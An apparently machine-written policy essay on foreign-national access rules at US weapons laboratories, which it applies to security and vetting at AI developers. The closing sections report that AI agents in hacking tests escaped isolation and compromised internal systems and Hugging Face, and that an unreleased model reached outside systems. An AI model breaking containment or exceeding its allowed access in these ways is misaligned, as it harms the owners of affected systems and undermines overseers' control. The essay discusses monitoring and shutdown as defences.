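The information worth protecting can overlap with the areas that need openness, although the committee wrote that it does not. For example, an academic's experiment on Livermore's giant laser could produce classified data. Livermore handles this by reviewing experiments beforehand rather than keeping academics out.

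A more serious weakness was that the committee as a group had not seen the classified assessments. It admitted that it could not judge for itself how much risk foreign contacts posed. Because there had apparently been no significant recent losses through foreign visitors or staff travel, it concluded that existing procedures had been "generally adequate". The only foreign national it knew of who had worked at a weapons laboratory and been involved in espionage was Klaus Fuchs, during the war.

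This record offers limited reassurance. One would expect most people who leak classified information to be citizens, because foreign nationals can't get clearances. The record may show that the fences work, but not how many visitors tried to get past them. The government might also have kept some cases secret.

### How a foreign scientist gets approval

In 2004 the Energy Department replaced the 1999 rules with the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2004), which it has since revised several times. The current version is the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), dated March 31, 2026. A scientist who wants to do unclassified research at a weapons laboratory goes through roughly these steps:

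1. The laboratory finds a host for the scientist and files a request. It lists the subject, the areas to visit, the dates and the department program that will benefit. The scientist supplies a résumé with no gaps in the last ten years.
2. The laboratory checks whether the law bars the scientist from entering.
3. Specialists decide whether the subject is sensitive and whether the scientist needs an export license. Export-controlled data is one example of a sensitive subject.
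4. If the case requires it, counterintelligence staff ask other government agencies whether they have information about the scientist. The department calls this an indices check.
5. A US citizen with the authority to approve access makes the decision and records it in a central database. This may be the laboratory's director or someone the director has chosen.
6. During the visit, the host is responsible for the scientist's conduct. The host must know enough about the work to understand what the scientist is doing.

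Scientists from sensitive countries need an indices check before they start. So does any foreign national who will work on a sensitive subject or enter an area more restricted than a property protection area. Congress has said these checks should take no more than 15 days, but the department recommends filing the request at least 45 days ahead.

The strictest checks apply to people from "countries of risk", a category that includes China. They must fill in a questionnaire about their PhD advisers, coauthors, patents, funding and any relatives who work for their country's government. They face a further review if their subject is marked restricted on the department's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging technologies that no other rule controls. The head of the local federal office must then agree to continue, someone must explain how the visit would benefit the United States,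 and an under secretary or a designee makes the final decision.

The matrix is close to what the 1999 committee advised against, since it covers unclassified research that might matter for economic competition. The department also now counts permanent residents as foreign nationals, which it did not do in 1999.

The table shows how the rules would apply to five scientists who want to work in a property protection area on a subject that isn't sensitive.

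| Scientist | What happens |
|---|---|
| French citizen | Ordinary approval, no indices check |
| Canadian citizen born in China | Questionnaire and indices check |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | The law allows entry, after a questionnaire and indices check |
| Chinese citizen without a green card | No entry without a special waiver |
| Citizen of both Iran and the United States | Exempt from the foreign access rules |

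Approval lasts up to two years for people from sensitive countries and up to four for most others. Foreign scientists already on the staff also face limits that affect their careers more than a red badge does. Someone from a sensitive country can't directly supervise a cleared employee without a waiver, and a scientist from a country of risk can't host a visitor from any sensitive country.

### The ban on citizens of four countries

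Congress added the ban to the annual defense act in December 2024. *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that both the House and the Senate had included a version in their bills. Senator Marco Rubio had proposed a similar ban for all the national laboratories, but Congress only updated the screening of foreign visitors at the other laboratories.

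The ban took effect on April 15, 2025, and covers citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A bill now before Congress would add Cuba. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the next year's defense act also contained restrictions on the four countries. That act put the ban in its current section of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*.

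Several groups can still enter:

- permanent residents of the United States, and people who are also US citizens
- inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency
- people taking part in exchanges on nonproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or other binding agreement.

For anyone else, the Secretary of Energy can grant a waiver but must certify four things to Congress at least 30 days before the visit. The visit must be in the national security interest, and the visitor must not learn anything classified. The department must have consulted other agencies about the risks. The background review must not have found any previously unreported links to the four countries' military or intelligence organizations. A laboratory is unlikely to seek a waiver under these conditions for a one-hour seminar. The department does not seem to have published how many waivers it has granted.

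The ban applies only to nonpublic areas that directly support NNSA's work. According to Ambrose, Congress's explanation of the 2024 act mentions the National Ignition Facility as a place the government could divide for this purpose. Dividing it would be awkward because the laser is shared. Sandia's Combustion Research Facility should be easier to exempt.

The department's order is broader than the law. It bars citizens of the four countries from "any facility" of a weapons laboratory except public areas, and it doesn't repeat the law's exception for permanent residents. The law permits the department to admit these residents but does not require it to, so a cautious laboratory could turn away people whom Congress exempted.

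Los Alamos also applied the ban to computer access. LANSCE's *NDAA*, a notice to outside users of the laboratory's neutron science center, announced that Los Alamos would withdraw physical and computer access from already approved citizens of the four countries. The current law mentions only admission to places, but it would make little sense to keep people out of a building and let them use its nonpublic computers from abroad.

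A Chinese engineer can still attend a public talk on Livermore's open campus. He could also discuss a joint project in a public area there, since the ban doesn't apply to such areas, but the laboratory would apparently still have to run the usual checks.

### The GATE Act

In March 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and five other senators introduced the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act), which would go further than the current ban in most ways.

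| | Present law | GATE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The same four and Cuba |
| National laboratories | Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia | All 17 |
| What it restricts | Entry to nonpublic areas | Access to premises, information or technology |
| Permanent residents | Exempt | Exempt |
| Nonproliferation exchanges | Exempt if under a binding agreement | No exemption |
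| When Congress hears of a waiver | At least 30 days before entry | Within 30 days after the waiver |

The bill's waiver would be easier to use in one respect, because the department would not have to wait 30 days after telling Congress. But the secretary would have to consult the department's counterintelligence office and a senior FBI official, and certify that the benefits outweighed the risks.

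The Senate bill went to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, whose chairman, Mike Lee, is one of its sponsors. Representative Pat Harrigan's House version, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has the same terms and is dated July 20, 2026. *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) reported on it that August. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill since then. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They could also try to add it to a defense act, as Congress did with the present ban.

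In January 2026, Cotton, Lee and nine other senators asked the Energy Department to ban Chinese nationals from the laboratories, according to the Office of Senator Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026). Cotton and Lee wrote again on June 23, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Lee (2026). They asked why Chinese nationals still work beside American scientists and whether those nationals can use export-controlled technology, according to IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026).

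The senators' numbers are large, but they cover all 17 laboratories. The fiscal 2024 figure comes from MeriTalk's report on the January letter, and the fiscal 2025 figures from the June letter.

| Who | Number | Period | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign visitors and assignees | 6,398 | 1998 | The three weapons laboratories |
| Chinese nationals approved for access | 3,200 | Fiscal 2024 | All |
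| Short-term visits by Chinese nationals | About 1,900 | Fiscal 2025 | All |
| Long-term research assignments of Chinese nationals | About 1,300 | Fiscal 2025 | All |
| Jobs held by Chinese nationals | About 2,100 | Fiscal 2025 | All |
| Uses of shared research facilities by Chinese nationals | More than 5,000 | Fiscal 2025 | All |

A recent total for the three weapons laboratories is hard to find. Some of the 2025 visits may have been to those laboratories, because the fiscal year began more than six months before the ban. Most were probably to laboratories the ban does not cover, such as Berkeley or Argonne.

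The rows also count different things, and one scientist could appear in several. A physicist who logs in to the same instrument ten times from Shanghai might account for ten of the 5,000 uses. The letter's figures may include green-card holders, since the department counts them as foreign nationals. The GATE Act would exempt them, so it could affect far fewer of the 2,100 jobs than the letter suggests.

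### Evidence for tighter limits

The most detailed public evidence comes from Strider Technologies, an American company that searches public records for signs of state-backed technology theft. In its 2022 study *The Los Alamos Club*, Strider identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then moved to research jobs in China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and 13 of those had joined Chinese government recruitment programs. Strider linked some of the 162 to work on hypersonic missiles, quieter submarines and warheads that penetrate deep underground.

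The idea of high fences has a gap. Classification protects documents and data, but does little to stop a foreign government from hiring someone with skills learned in open research. A scientist who learns advanced fluid dynamics at Los Alamos could later design missiles in China without having taken any secrets.

Strider's count does not show that any of the 162 passed on classified information. It works out to about five people a year. It also leaves out how many other Chinese scientists stayed in the United States, some of whom may have helped the weapons program. According to Strider, at least one of the former staff members held a Q clearance. That person must have been a US citizen, so neither the present ban nor the GATE Act would have kept them out.

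The senators also cite China's National Intelligence Law, which they say requires Chinese citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. The law is a reasonable cause for concern even about a visitor with no wish to spy, especially one with family in China. But it is not evidence of how often the Chinese government has demanded such help from laboratory visitors.

Energy Department officials agree that the threat is real. Jeremy Ison, chief of staff to the under secretary for science, told lawmakers, "I have seen how foreign governments try to exploit research environments," according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. He described the department's response as "disciplined, targeted", which sounds more like the risk matrix than a ban by nationality.

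In March 2025, Lee asked the directors of Los Alamos and two other laboratories about reports that researchers had used the Chinese military's supercomputers, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Senate Energy chair Lee seeks answers on lab researchers using Chinese computers* (2025). If the reports are right, the laboratories need better rules for joint projects abroad, because keeping Chinese citizens out of buildings in New Mexico would not fix the problem.

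The department's access order dated from January 15, 2021, five days before President Biden took office, and remained in force until March 2026. In a U.S. Senate hearing transcript, one speaker blamed Biden for loosening restrictions from the first Trump administration, but any loosening must have been in other rules or in how officials applied them.

Supporters of the ban have not publicly identified a foreign visitor who obtained classified information at a weapons laboratory in recent decades. Such a case might be classified. That possibility is a fair reason for caution at places that hold nuclear secrets, but outsiders can't use it to judge how strict the rules should be.

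### Evidence for foreign contacts

Visiting foreign scientists can teach laboratory staff things that are hard to learn from a paper, such as how to make a difficult instrument work. The National Academies pointed out that the Energy Department's laboratories do only 1 to 2 percent of the world's research, so they depend on what others discover. That is a weaker argument for inviting foreign scientists, because a Livermore physicist can read much of that research in journals.

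Recruitment is a better reason to admit foreign scientists. In the mid-1990s, about 52 percent of doctoral students in American science and engineering programs were not US citizens. A laboratory that turns many of them away has fewer good candidates for postdoctoral jobs, and some of the people it loses might later have become citizens and worked on weapons. But the 52 percent included permanent residents, whom the present ban exempts. Most of the others came from outside the four countries it covers or could have been hired elsewhere in the United States.

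Contact with foreign weapons experts has had direct security benefits. In the 1990s, laboratory staff helped Russia protect and track its weapons-grade nuclear material, which required visits in both directions. The committee warned that if the United States refused even controlled access to its weapons laboratories, other countries would refuse American inspectors.

The Biden administration made a similar objection to an earlier version of the ban. It said the measure would "severely limit" contact with Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the American Institute of Physics. It also argued that existing screening dealt with threats from visitors. Congress partly answered the objection with the exception for nonproliferation exchanges. The exception covers exchanges under binding agreements, so it may not help experts who want to talk informally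 before their governments have reached an agreement.

In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory that does unclassified research on measurement, told researchers that noncitizens could stay for only three years, including time already served. Some began looking for new jobs and even new countries, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). The policy covers all noncitizens, so it probably does more damage than a ban on citizens of four countries would.

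The White House's August 2026 science strategy also calls for "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in fields important to national security (Graham 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). The administration could still recruit abroad under the present ban, but the GATE Act would make it harder to recruit from China, whose scientists are discussed most in this debate.

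Opponents of the ban have not shown how much it has harmed the weapons laboratories since April 2025. None of the three laboratories has published how many users it turned away, how many experiments it lost or whether fewer foreign scientists now apply. Alberts and colleagues' warning that other countries would retaliate is plausible, but it was a prediction.

The present ban is easier to defend than the GATE Act. At Livermore, a visitor may work a short walk from warhead designers, and the ban's exemptions for some people and areas limit the harm to science. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an hour's drive away, does no classified research. Under Berkeley Lab's *Site Access and Security* (2026), foreign visitors still have to show a passport and pass screening under the same department order. Extending the ban to Berkeley would protect only unclassified technology, so the GATE Act's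 supporters need to show that the existing checks on that technology are failing.

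## What the laboratories' experience suggests for AI developers

AI developers now face versions of many of the weapons laboratories' problems. They publish some research, restrict the rest, and employ many people who could not get a US security clearance. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly imposed a rule on Anthropic's foreign staff that was much stricter than the laboratories' ban on citizens of four countries. The laboratories' experience should be useful to these companies, but what worked at Livermore or Los Alamos often depended on conditions that don't hold at a company selling AI models.

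### How AI developers divide their work

In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed account of how it had designed and trained GPT-3, then its largest language model. The leading companies now guard that kind of information. They still publish safety policies, accounts of incidents and some research, and some of them release the weights of less capable models. They don't publish full lists of who can see what, so this table is approximate and based on their documents and press reports.

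| Material | Who can usually get it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety policies, incident reports, some research papers | Anyone |
| The leading released models | Customers, who can use them online but can't download the weights |
| Unreleased models | Some staff and government evaluators |
| Weights, source code and training methods | Staff who need them for their work |
| Tests of a model's ability to help with hacking or weapons | Selected staff, though companies publish some results |

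The government evaluators work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 the center had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). A company may also withhold a finished model from the public because of the model's capabilities. Anthropic at first held back Mythos, which could find security flaws in almost all websites, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026).

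OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for models in research, models its staff use and models it releases. The company's published commitments are less complete for models it has not released. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to certain advanced models once outsiders can use them, but only in some cases to models used inside the company.

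Developers can publish results from a system they keep restricted. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. A mathematician can check a published proof without access to the model that wrote it.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to a campus that does both open and classified research, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who found it. But if a company publishes a claim that an unreleased model is safe, outsiders can't check it without using the model.

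The companies have also started to divide their buildings. According to a Financial Times investigation summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of its offices. At Meta, the laboratory working on the most advanced AI has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff.

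It is unclear how many employees of these companies hold government clearances. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on its board, but people who used to work in intelligence may not still have clearances. OpenAI staff would need a clearance to work on the copy of its model on Venado, the classified supercomputer at Los Alamos.

Their concern about insiders is reasonable. In a stock market filing that Constantin quotes, Anthropic said that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid a recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. He was not authorized to enter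 the room. OpenAI staff found the device about two days after it was installed. As of mid-October prosecutors had not charged the engineer with espionage, and Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

### Proposals for vetting staff

Researchers responded to the arrest by calling for tighter controls on employees' access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). Khawam and Schnabel had already proposed a detailed system in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026).

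Khawam and Schnabel start from US export law. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to China. Defense and chip companies have dealt with that rule for decades by writing technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Khawam and Schnabel want every leading AI developer with foreign staff near such technology to have a plan, with checks that depend on what each person can access.

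| Access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Legal status and a search of government watch lists |
| People who use unreleased models or test for hacking and weapons ability | A closer look at travel, contacts and business ties to certain countries |
| The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, based on the government's clearance guidelines |

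The plans would also have companies log what staff type into internal models and what the models produce. A weapons laboratory can track much of the access to controlled information by recording who opened which file, but an AI model can generate controlled information that was never in a file.

Some Chinese citizens would still need an export license. Each application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. The government's policy is to deny licenses for military technology to Chinese citizens, so a company would probably have to exclude them from some tests of whether a model can help make weapons. Just Security argues that a good plan would limit these exclusions to a few jobs.

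The companies may also need the government's help with vetting. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 offers it, partly through the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. When an employer buys a background report from an outside investigator, California law requires the employer to describe the inquiry to the employee, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation.

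This would solve the legal problem but hurt employees, because someone who loses access over a secret recommendation can't correct a mistake in it. James Doyle had no appeal when Los Alamos withdrew his access to intelligence. Even uncleared Americans who fail a background check at Los Alamos can appeal. Staff at AI companies should have at least the same right, with a reviewer who can see the evidence.

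Other proposals would give the government a larger role. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank, wants it to help advanced AI data centers screen their staff. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program, including personnel security, to reach a standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the companies' security should not be a private business decision at all. They have a point, since a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model weights, and RAND, a research organization, identifies competitive pressure as a weakness of voluntary commitments.

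A few investors and executives want the industry to focus on hiring US citizens. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, repeated this view after the OpenAI arrest, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team has argued instead for giving foreign AI staff a faster route to citizenship. She estimated that a significant number of the company's employees were not citizens.

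The main objection to hiring only citizens is the number of people it would exclude. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) reports that most people in the country with PhD-level AI skills were born abroad. Both figures include many people who have become citizens, so neither gives the share who could not get a clearance. But that share is probably far higher than among warhead designers, who all have to be citizens.

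Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and prefers safeguards for clearly defined subjects. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) makes a related argument about research grants. A scientist whom the government turns down for security reasons still has the idea and may seek money elsewhere, in rare cases from a hostile state. An AI researcher who loses a job over nationality would have more than an idea to take elsewhere.

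Graded vetting also raises practical doubts. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* that the Pentagon's program for checking the foreign ties of researchers it funds was short of staff. Experts warned that the AI tools meant to help could miss real espionage unless people made the final decision. If the same agencies had to vet thousands of AI employees, long waits would be likely. Even vetting done well has limits, since Wen Ho Lee had a Q clearance and nobody suspected Klaus Fuchs.

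Graded checks still seem much better than a ban based on nationality, because they would cover citizens who could copy the weights and would leave most foreign employees alone.

### The cost of waiting, in an invented example

AI companies' model weights are not generally classified, so handling them does not usually require a clearance. The following example uses an invented company and invented numbers, and assumes that a new law requires clearances for the most sensitive work at such companies.

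The company has 250 restricted posts. People who are ineligible for a clearance hold 40 percent of them, so it must refill those 100 posts or get exemptions for them. The other 150 people are eligible but must wait nine months for clearance, and they may not do restricted work until then. If they have nothing else useful to do, the company loses 150 × 9 = 1,350 person-months of work, or 112.5 person-years.

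If they can do open work in the meantime, such as studying released models, the loss is smaller. It falls to 675 person-months if a month of open work is worth half as much to the company as a month of restricted work, and to 270 if it is worth 80 percent as much.

The other 100 posts add to the loss. Suppose the company gets no exemptions, takes four months to hire each replacement, and then waits nine months for the clearance. Open work can't make up for the four months a post is empty, but it reduces the loss during the nine-month wait.

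| Value of open work, compared with restricted work | Loss from the 150 who wait | Loss from the 100 replacements | Total person-months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 1,300 | 2,650 |
| 50% | 675 | 850 | 1,525 |
| 80% | 270 | 580 | 850 |

These totals don't show who is waiting. If six of the 150 are the only people who know how to recover a failed training run, their absence could stop the whole project. Five or six frontier releases could also pass during the nine-month wait for clearances. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker's median of 49 days between such releases by a leading developer in 2026.

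The law could avoid most of what the first column lists by letting existing staff keep their access while investigators check their backgrounds. These staff already know the company's methods, so sending them away for nine months would protect few secrets. The government could still withhold access during the check from people who can copy the weights. New staff would have to wait, as they do at the weapons laboratories, and would need open work in the meantime.

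The company also has to decide what to do with the 100 people who lose their posts. It can keep them on open work and pay 100 extra salaries, or dismiss them, in which case competitors in other countries could hire people who know how its models work.

### Define narrowly what is protected

The weapons laboratories can run open research because staff usually know what is secret. The law defines Restricted Data, and classifiers start from a list of subjects that they presume to be open. The idea of "high fences around narrow areas" depends on staff knowing what is secret. The National Academies called for "a clear and precise definition" of what to protect and for training that teaches staff where the boundaries are. Their examples included biotechnology companies, which may encourage staff to publish scientific advances but keep details of products under development secret.

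Model weights are easy to define because they are particular files, and a company can list every copy. Training methods are harder to define. A researcher who finds a better way to choose training data may not know whether it is publishable science or a trade secret, and the answer could soon change if a competitor publishes the same idea.

No legal category for AI works like Restricted Data. According to R&D World, the executive order of June 2, 2026, tests a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark and lets the administration decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Without a published boundary, a company can't teach its staff where it lies. The order also deals with whole models, so it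 would not tell a researcher which methods she may discuss.

Each company could write its own short list of what to keep secret. The list would include model weights, models without their safeguards, and detailed results showing how a model could help make a weapon. A training method could go on the list for six months and then come off unless someone made a case for keeping it. Nuclear secrets don't expire this way, but a warhead design stays useful much longer than most training methods. Information about weapons would need a different rule, since a recipe for a dangerous virus does not become safer when a new model comes out.

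US officials are not allowed to classify information to hide an error, but an AI company may keep a safety problem confidential simply because disclosing it would put off customers. Labeling trade secrets and security secrets separately would help, because a manager who wants to block a paper would then have to say which kind of harm publishing it would do.

### Give people without access real work and standing

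Livermore could hire Cole Pruitt as a postdoc and later move him into weapons design because his open research on nuclear reactions was valuable in itself. This kind of career depends on having open problems close to the secret ones and on other scientists respecting the results.

AI developers have plenty of problems that staff without restricted access can work on, such as finding flaws in released models, developing better tests and studying how a small model represents facts. A large model often has much in common with a smaller one from the same company, as El Capitan has with Tuolumne, so the results may transfer. But a safety method that works on last year's model may fail on the next one, and only staff with access to the new model can test whether it does.

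The standing of researchers who don't work on the newest model is more doubtful. At a company whose products depend on that model, the people who build it are likely to have the most influence, much as warhead designers did at Livermore. A researcher elsewhere at Meta can see that colleagues work in a building she is not allowed to enter. If the company also restricts what she publishes, she is excluded from that work without gaining a reputation outside the company.

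The National Academies warned that most first-rate researchers find life "behind the fence" unattractive. AI companies may have the opposite problem, with their best researchers preferring restricted work. A company can make open work more attractive by promoting people for it and inviting more of the people who do it to internal talks. Wartime Los Alamos let scientists with white badges hear about nearly everything, but everyone there had a clearance, so an AI company would need to decide which talks are suitable for researchers who do open work.

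Foreign staff have more to worry about because their position can change suddenly, and someone who might lose access next year has a good reason to take an offer elsewhere now. After the October arrest, OpenAI employees discussed whether the administration would press the company not to hire foreign nationals, according to Slashdot. Federal policy has also been inconsistent. The August 2026 science strategy promised to attract talent from abroad, but Graham notes that the previous year's National Security Strategy had said global talent "undercuts American workers".

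The evidence from the laboratories is also weak, because the best interviews about status are from the Cold War. AI companies could ask their own employees about status and compare promotion rates for people with and without access.

### Separate networks as well as rooms

Wen Ho Lee moved secret files to an open computer system despite the fences and badges. The laboratories responded by putting hardware barriers between classified and open computers and requiring two people to approve transfers.

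These barriers depend on there being few legitimate reasons to move the secrets out. Warhead designers work for the government and can do their calculations on an isolated network. An AI company earns money by running its weights on servers that customers reach over the internet. It can keep customers from copying the weights, but it can't cut those servers off from everyone outside.

Research and training are easier to isolate. OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A two-person rule for copying weights should disrupt little work, since few employees ever have a good reason to copy them. Companies would also have to control portable storage, since after Los Alamos had separated its networks, Lee made another tape directly from a secure computer.

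Network security can't protect a secret that someone can remember and repeat. Nobody could memorize a large model's weights, but a researcher can explain a useful training method over lunch. That may be why someone would put a recorder in a conference room. Companies can guard against this by banning personal devices from meeting rooms and checking the equipment in them, as the laboratories do in limited areas.

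AI developers can't do much when a researcher changes jobs. A warhead designer who leaves Livermore is still bound by the law on Restricted Data. AI companies can use contracts and trade secret law, but California, where many of them are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

A company could limit the damage from a leak by telling each researcher less, as General Groves wanted to do at Los Alamos. This would slow the work, and for training methods the delay would probably do more harm than the secrecy prevented. If a method is out of date within months, a leak does less harm and a delay does relatively more. In this respect AI developers resemble wartime Los Alamos more than the Cold War laboratories. Access to weights should be much more tightly limited, because researchers can improve a model's training without being able to copy its weights.

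### Provide a place to meet outsiders

Livermore's open campus let staff meet foreign visitors without weeks of paperwork. AI developers have less of this problem because their offices are not government sites. OpenAI already keeps its public and private meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, according to Constantin.

Outside researchers are more likely to need access to restricted material at an AI developer than at a weapons laboratory. Sandia could put its Combustion Research Facility outside the fence because engineers could study a truck engine without learning anything about warheads. But a university researcher testing whether an unreleased model deceives its users has to study the restricted model itself, so a separate building would not help.

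The way outsiders use Livermore's laser is a better precedent. They propose experiments, reviewers check the proposals for possible secrets, and a staff member helps carry out the experiments. An AI company could let an outside researcher send questions to an unreleased model on a separate system and keep the answers, without giving them the weights. The government's 40 or more assessments suggest that companies can provide this kind of access to trusted evaluators.

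University researchers would need some protection from the company's interests. The company might prefer to admit people unlikely to find anything embarrassing, or withdraw researchers' computing time before a product launch. It could reserve a fixed share of its computing for outside studies and let independent scientists choose among the proposals. Reviewers would still have to check the results before publication, because a paper on how to get around a model's safeguards could help people misuse the model.

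### Avoid site-wide crackdowns after one lapse

Pete Nanos could have ordered a narrower halt when he shut down nearly all of Los Alamos in 2004, because managers could tell which activities involved classified disks or dangerous equipment.

Anthropic could not make that kind of distinction in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to two new models by "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic had no way to sort its customers by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

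The comparison with Los Alamos is loose, because no employee's lapse caused the order. But the order shows how quickly a rule about foreigners can become a shutdown for everybody. The government paid for nearly all of the Nanos shutdown, whereas Anthropic is a commercial company. It was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Fortune (2026) asked whether investors had allowed for the chance that the government would switch off the company's main product overnight.

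A company can prepare by recording which employees have access to which models and setting up a way to withdraw one kind of access at a time. The government would also have to write orders that a company can apply selectively.

OpenAI has tried narrower pauses. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These measures addressed the risk much more directly than sending visiting magnet researchers home from Los Alamos did.

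A broad pause is sometimes easier to justify for AI than for people. If one copy of a model attacks a computer system, every copy may be capable of doing the same, so stopping all of them until engineers understand the cause can be proportionate. The same reasoning does not apply to a laboratory's employees, including its foreign employees, because they are separate people. One physicist's rule violation or one foreign engineer's arrest is poor evidence about the rest.

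### Access rules for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task by using tools, for example to run programs or send messages. The weapons laboratories designed their clearances and badges for people, but agents now do research inside AI companies and can reach some of the same secrets as the employees.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to isolate them during tests of hacking ability. They compromised parts of the company's internal research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the tests but had not told them to attack Hugging Face.

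A need-to-know rule would help with agents too. An agent fixing a payroll program has no reason to read training code, and one that writes an experiment shouldn't be able to approve its own access to more data. An employee without access to a restricted file might also ask an agent that has access to summarize it, a problem that rarely arises with badges. The agent should therefore have no more access than the person it is working for, and any summary it writes should carry the same restrictions as the file.

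An investigator can ask whether a physicist has debts or relatives under pressure abroad, but background checks don't work on AI agents, so a company has to rely on testing and supervision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, and that the July incident showed that isolated computers alone could not contain the models. This monitoring is the closest equivalent to the escort who stays with an uncleared visitor in a limited area. Software can watch far more agents than an escort can watch visitors, but a fault in it could leave all the agents unsupervised at once.

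Withdrawing an AI agent's access should be easier than withdrawing a person's. When Los Alamos barred Lee from his division, nobody told the computer help desk, which let him back in. A company can stop an agent by shutting down the program that runs it, provided the company knows where every copy is running.
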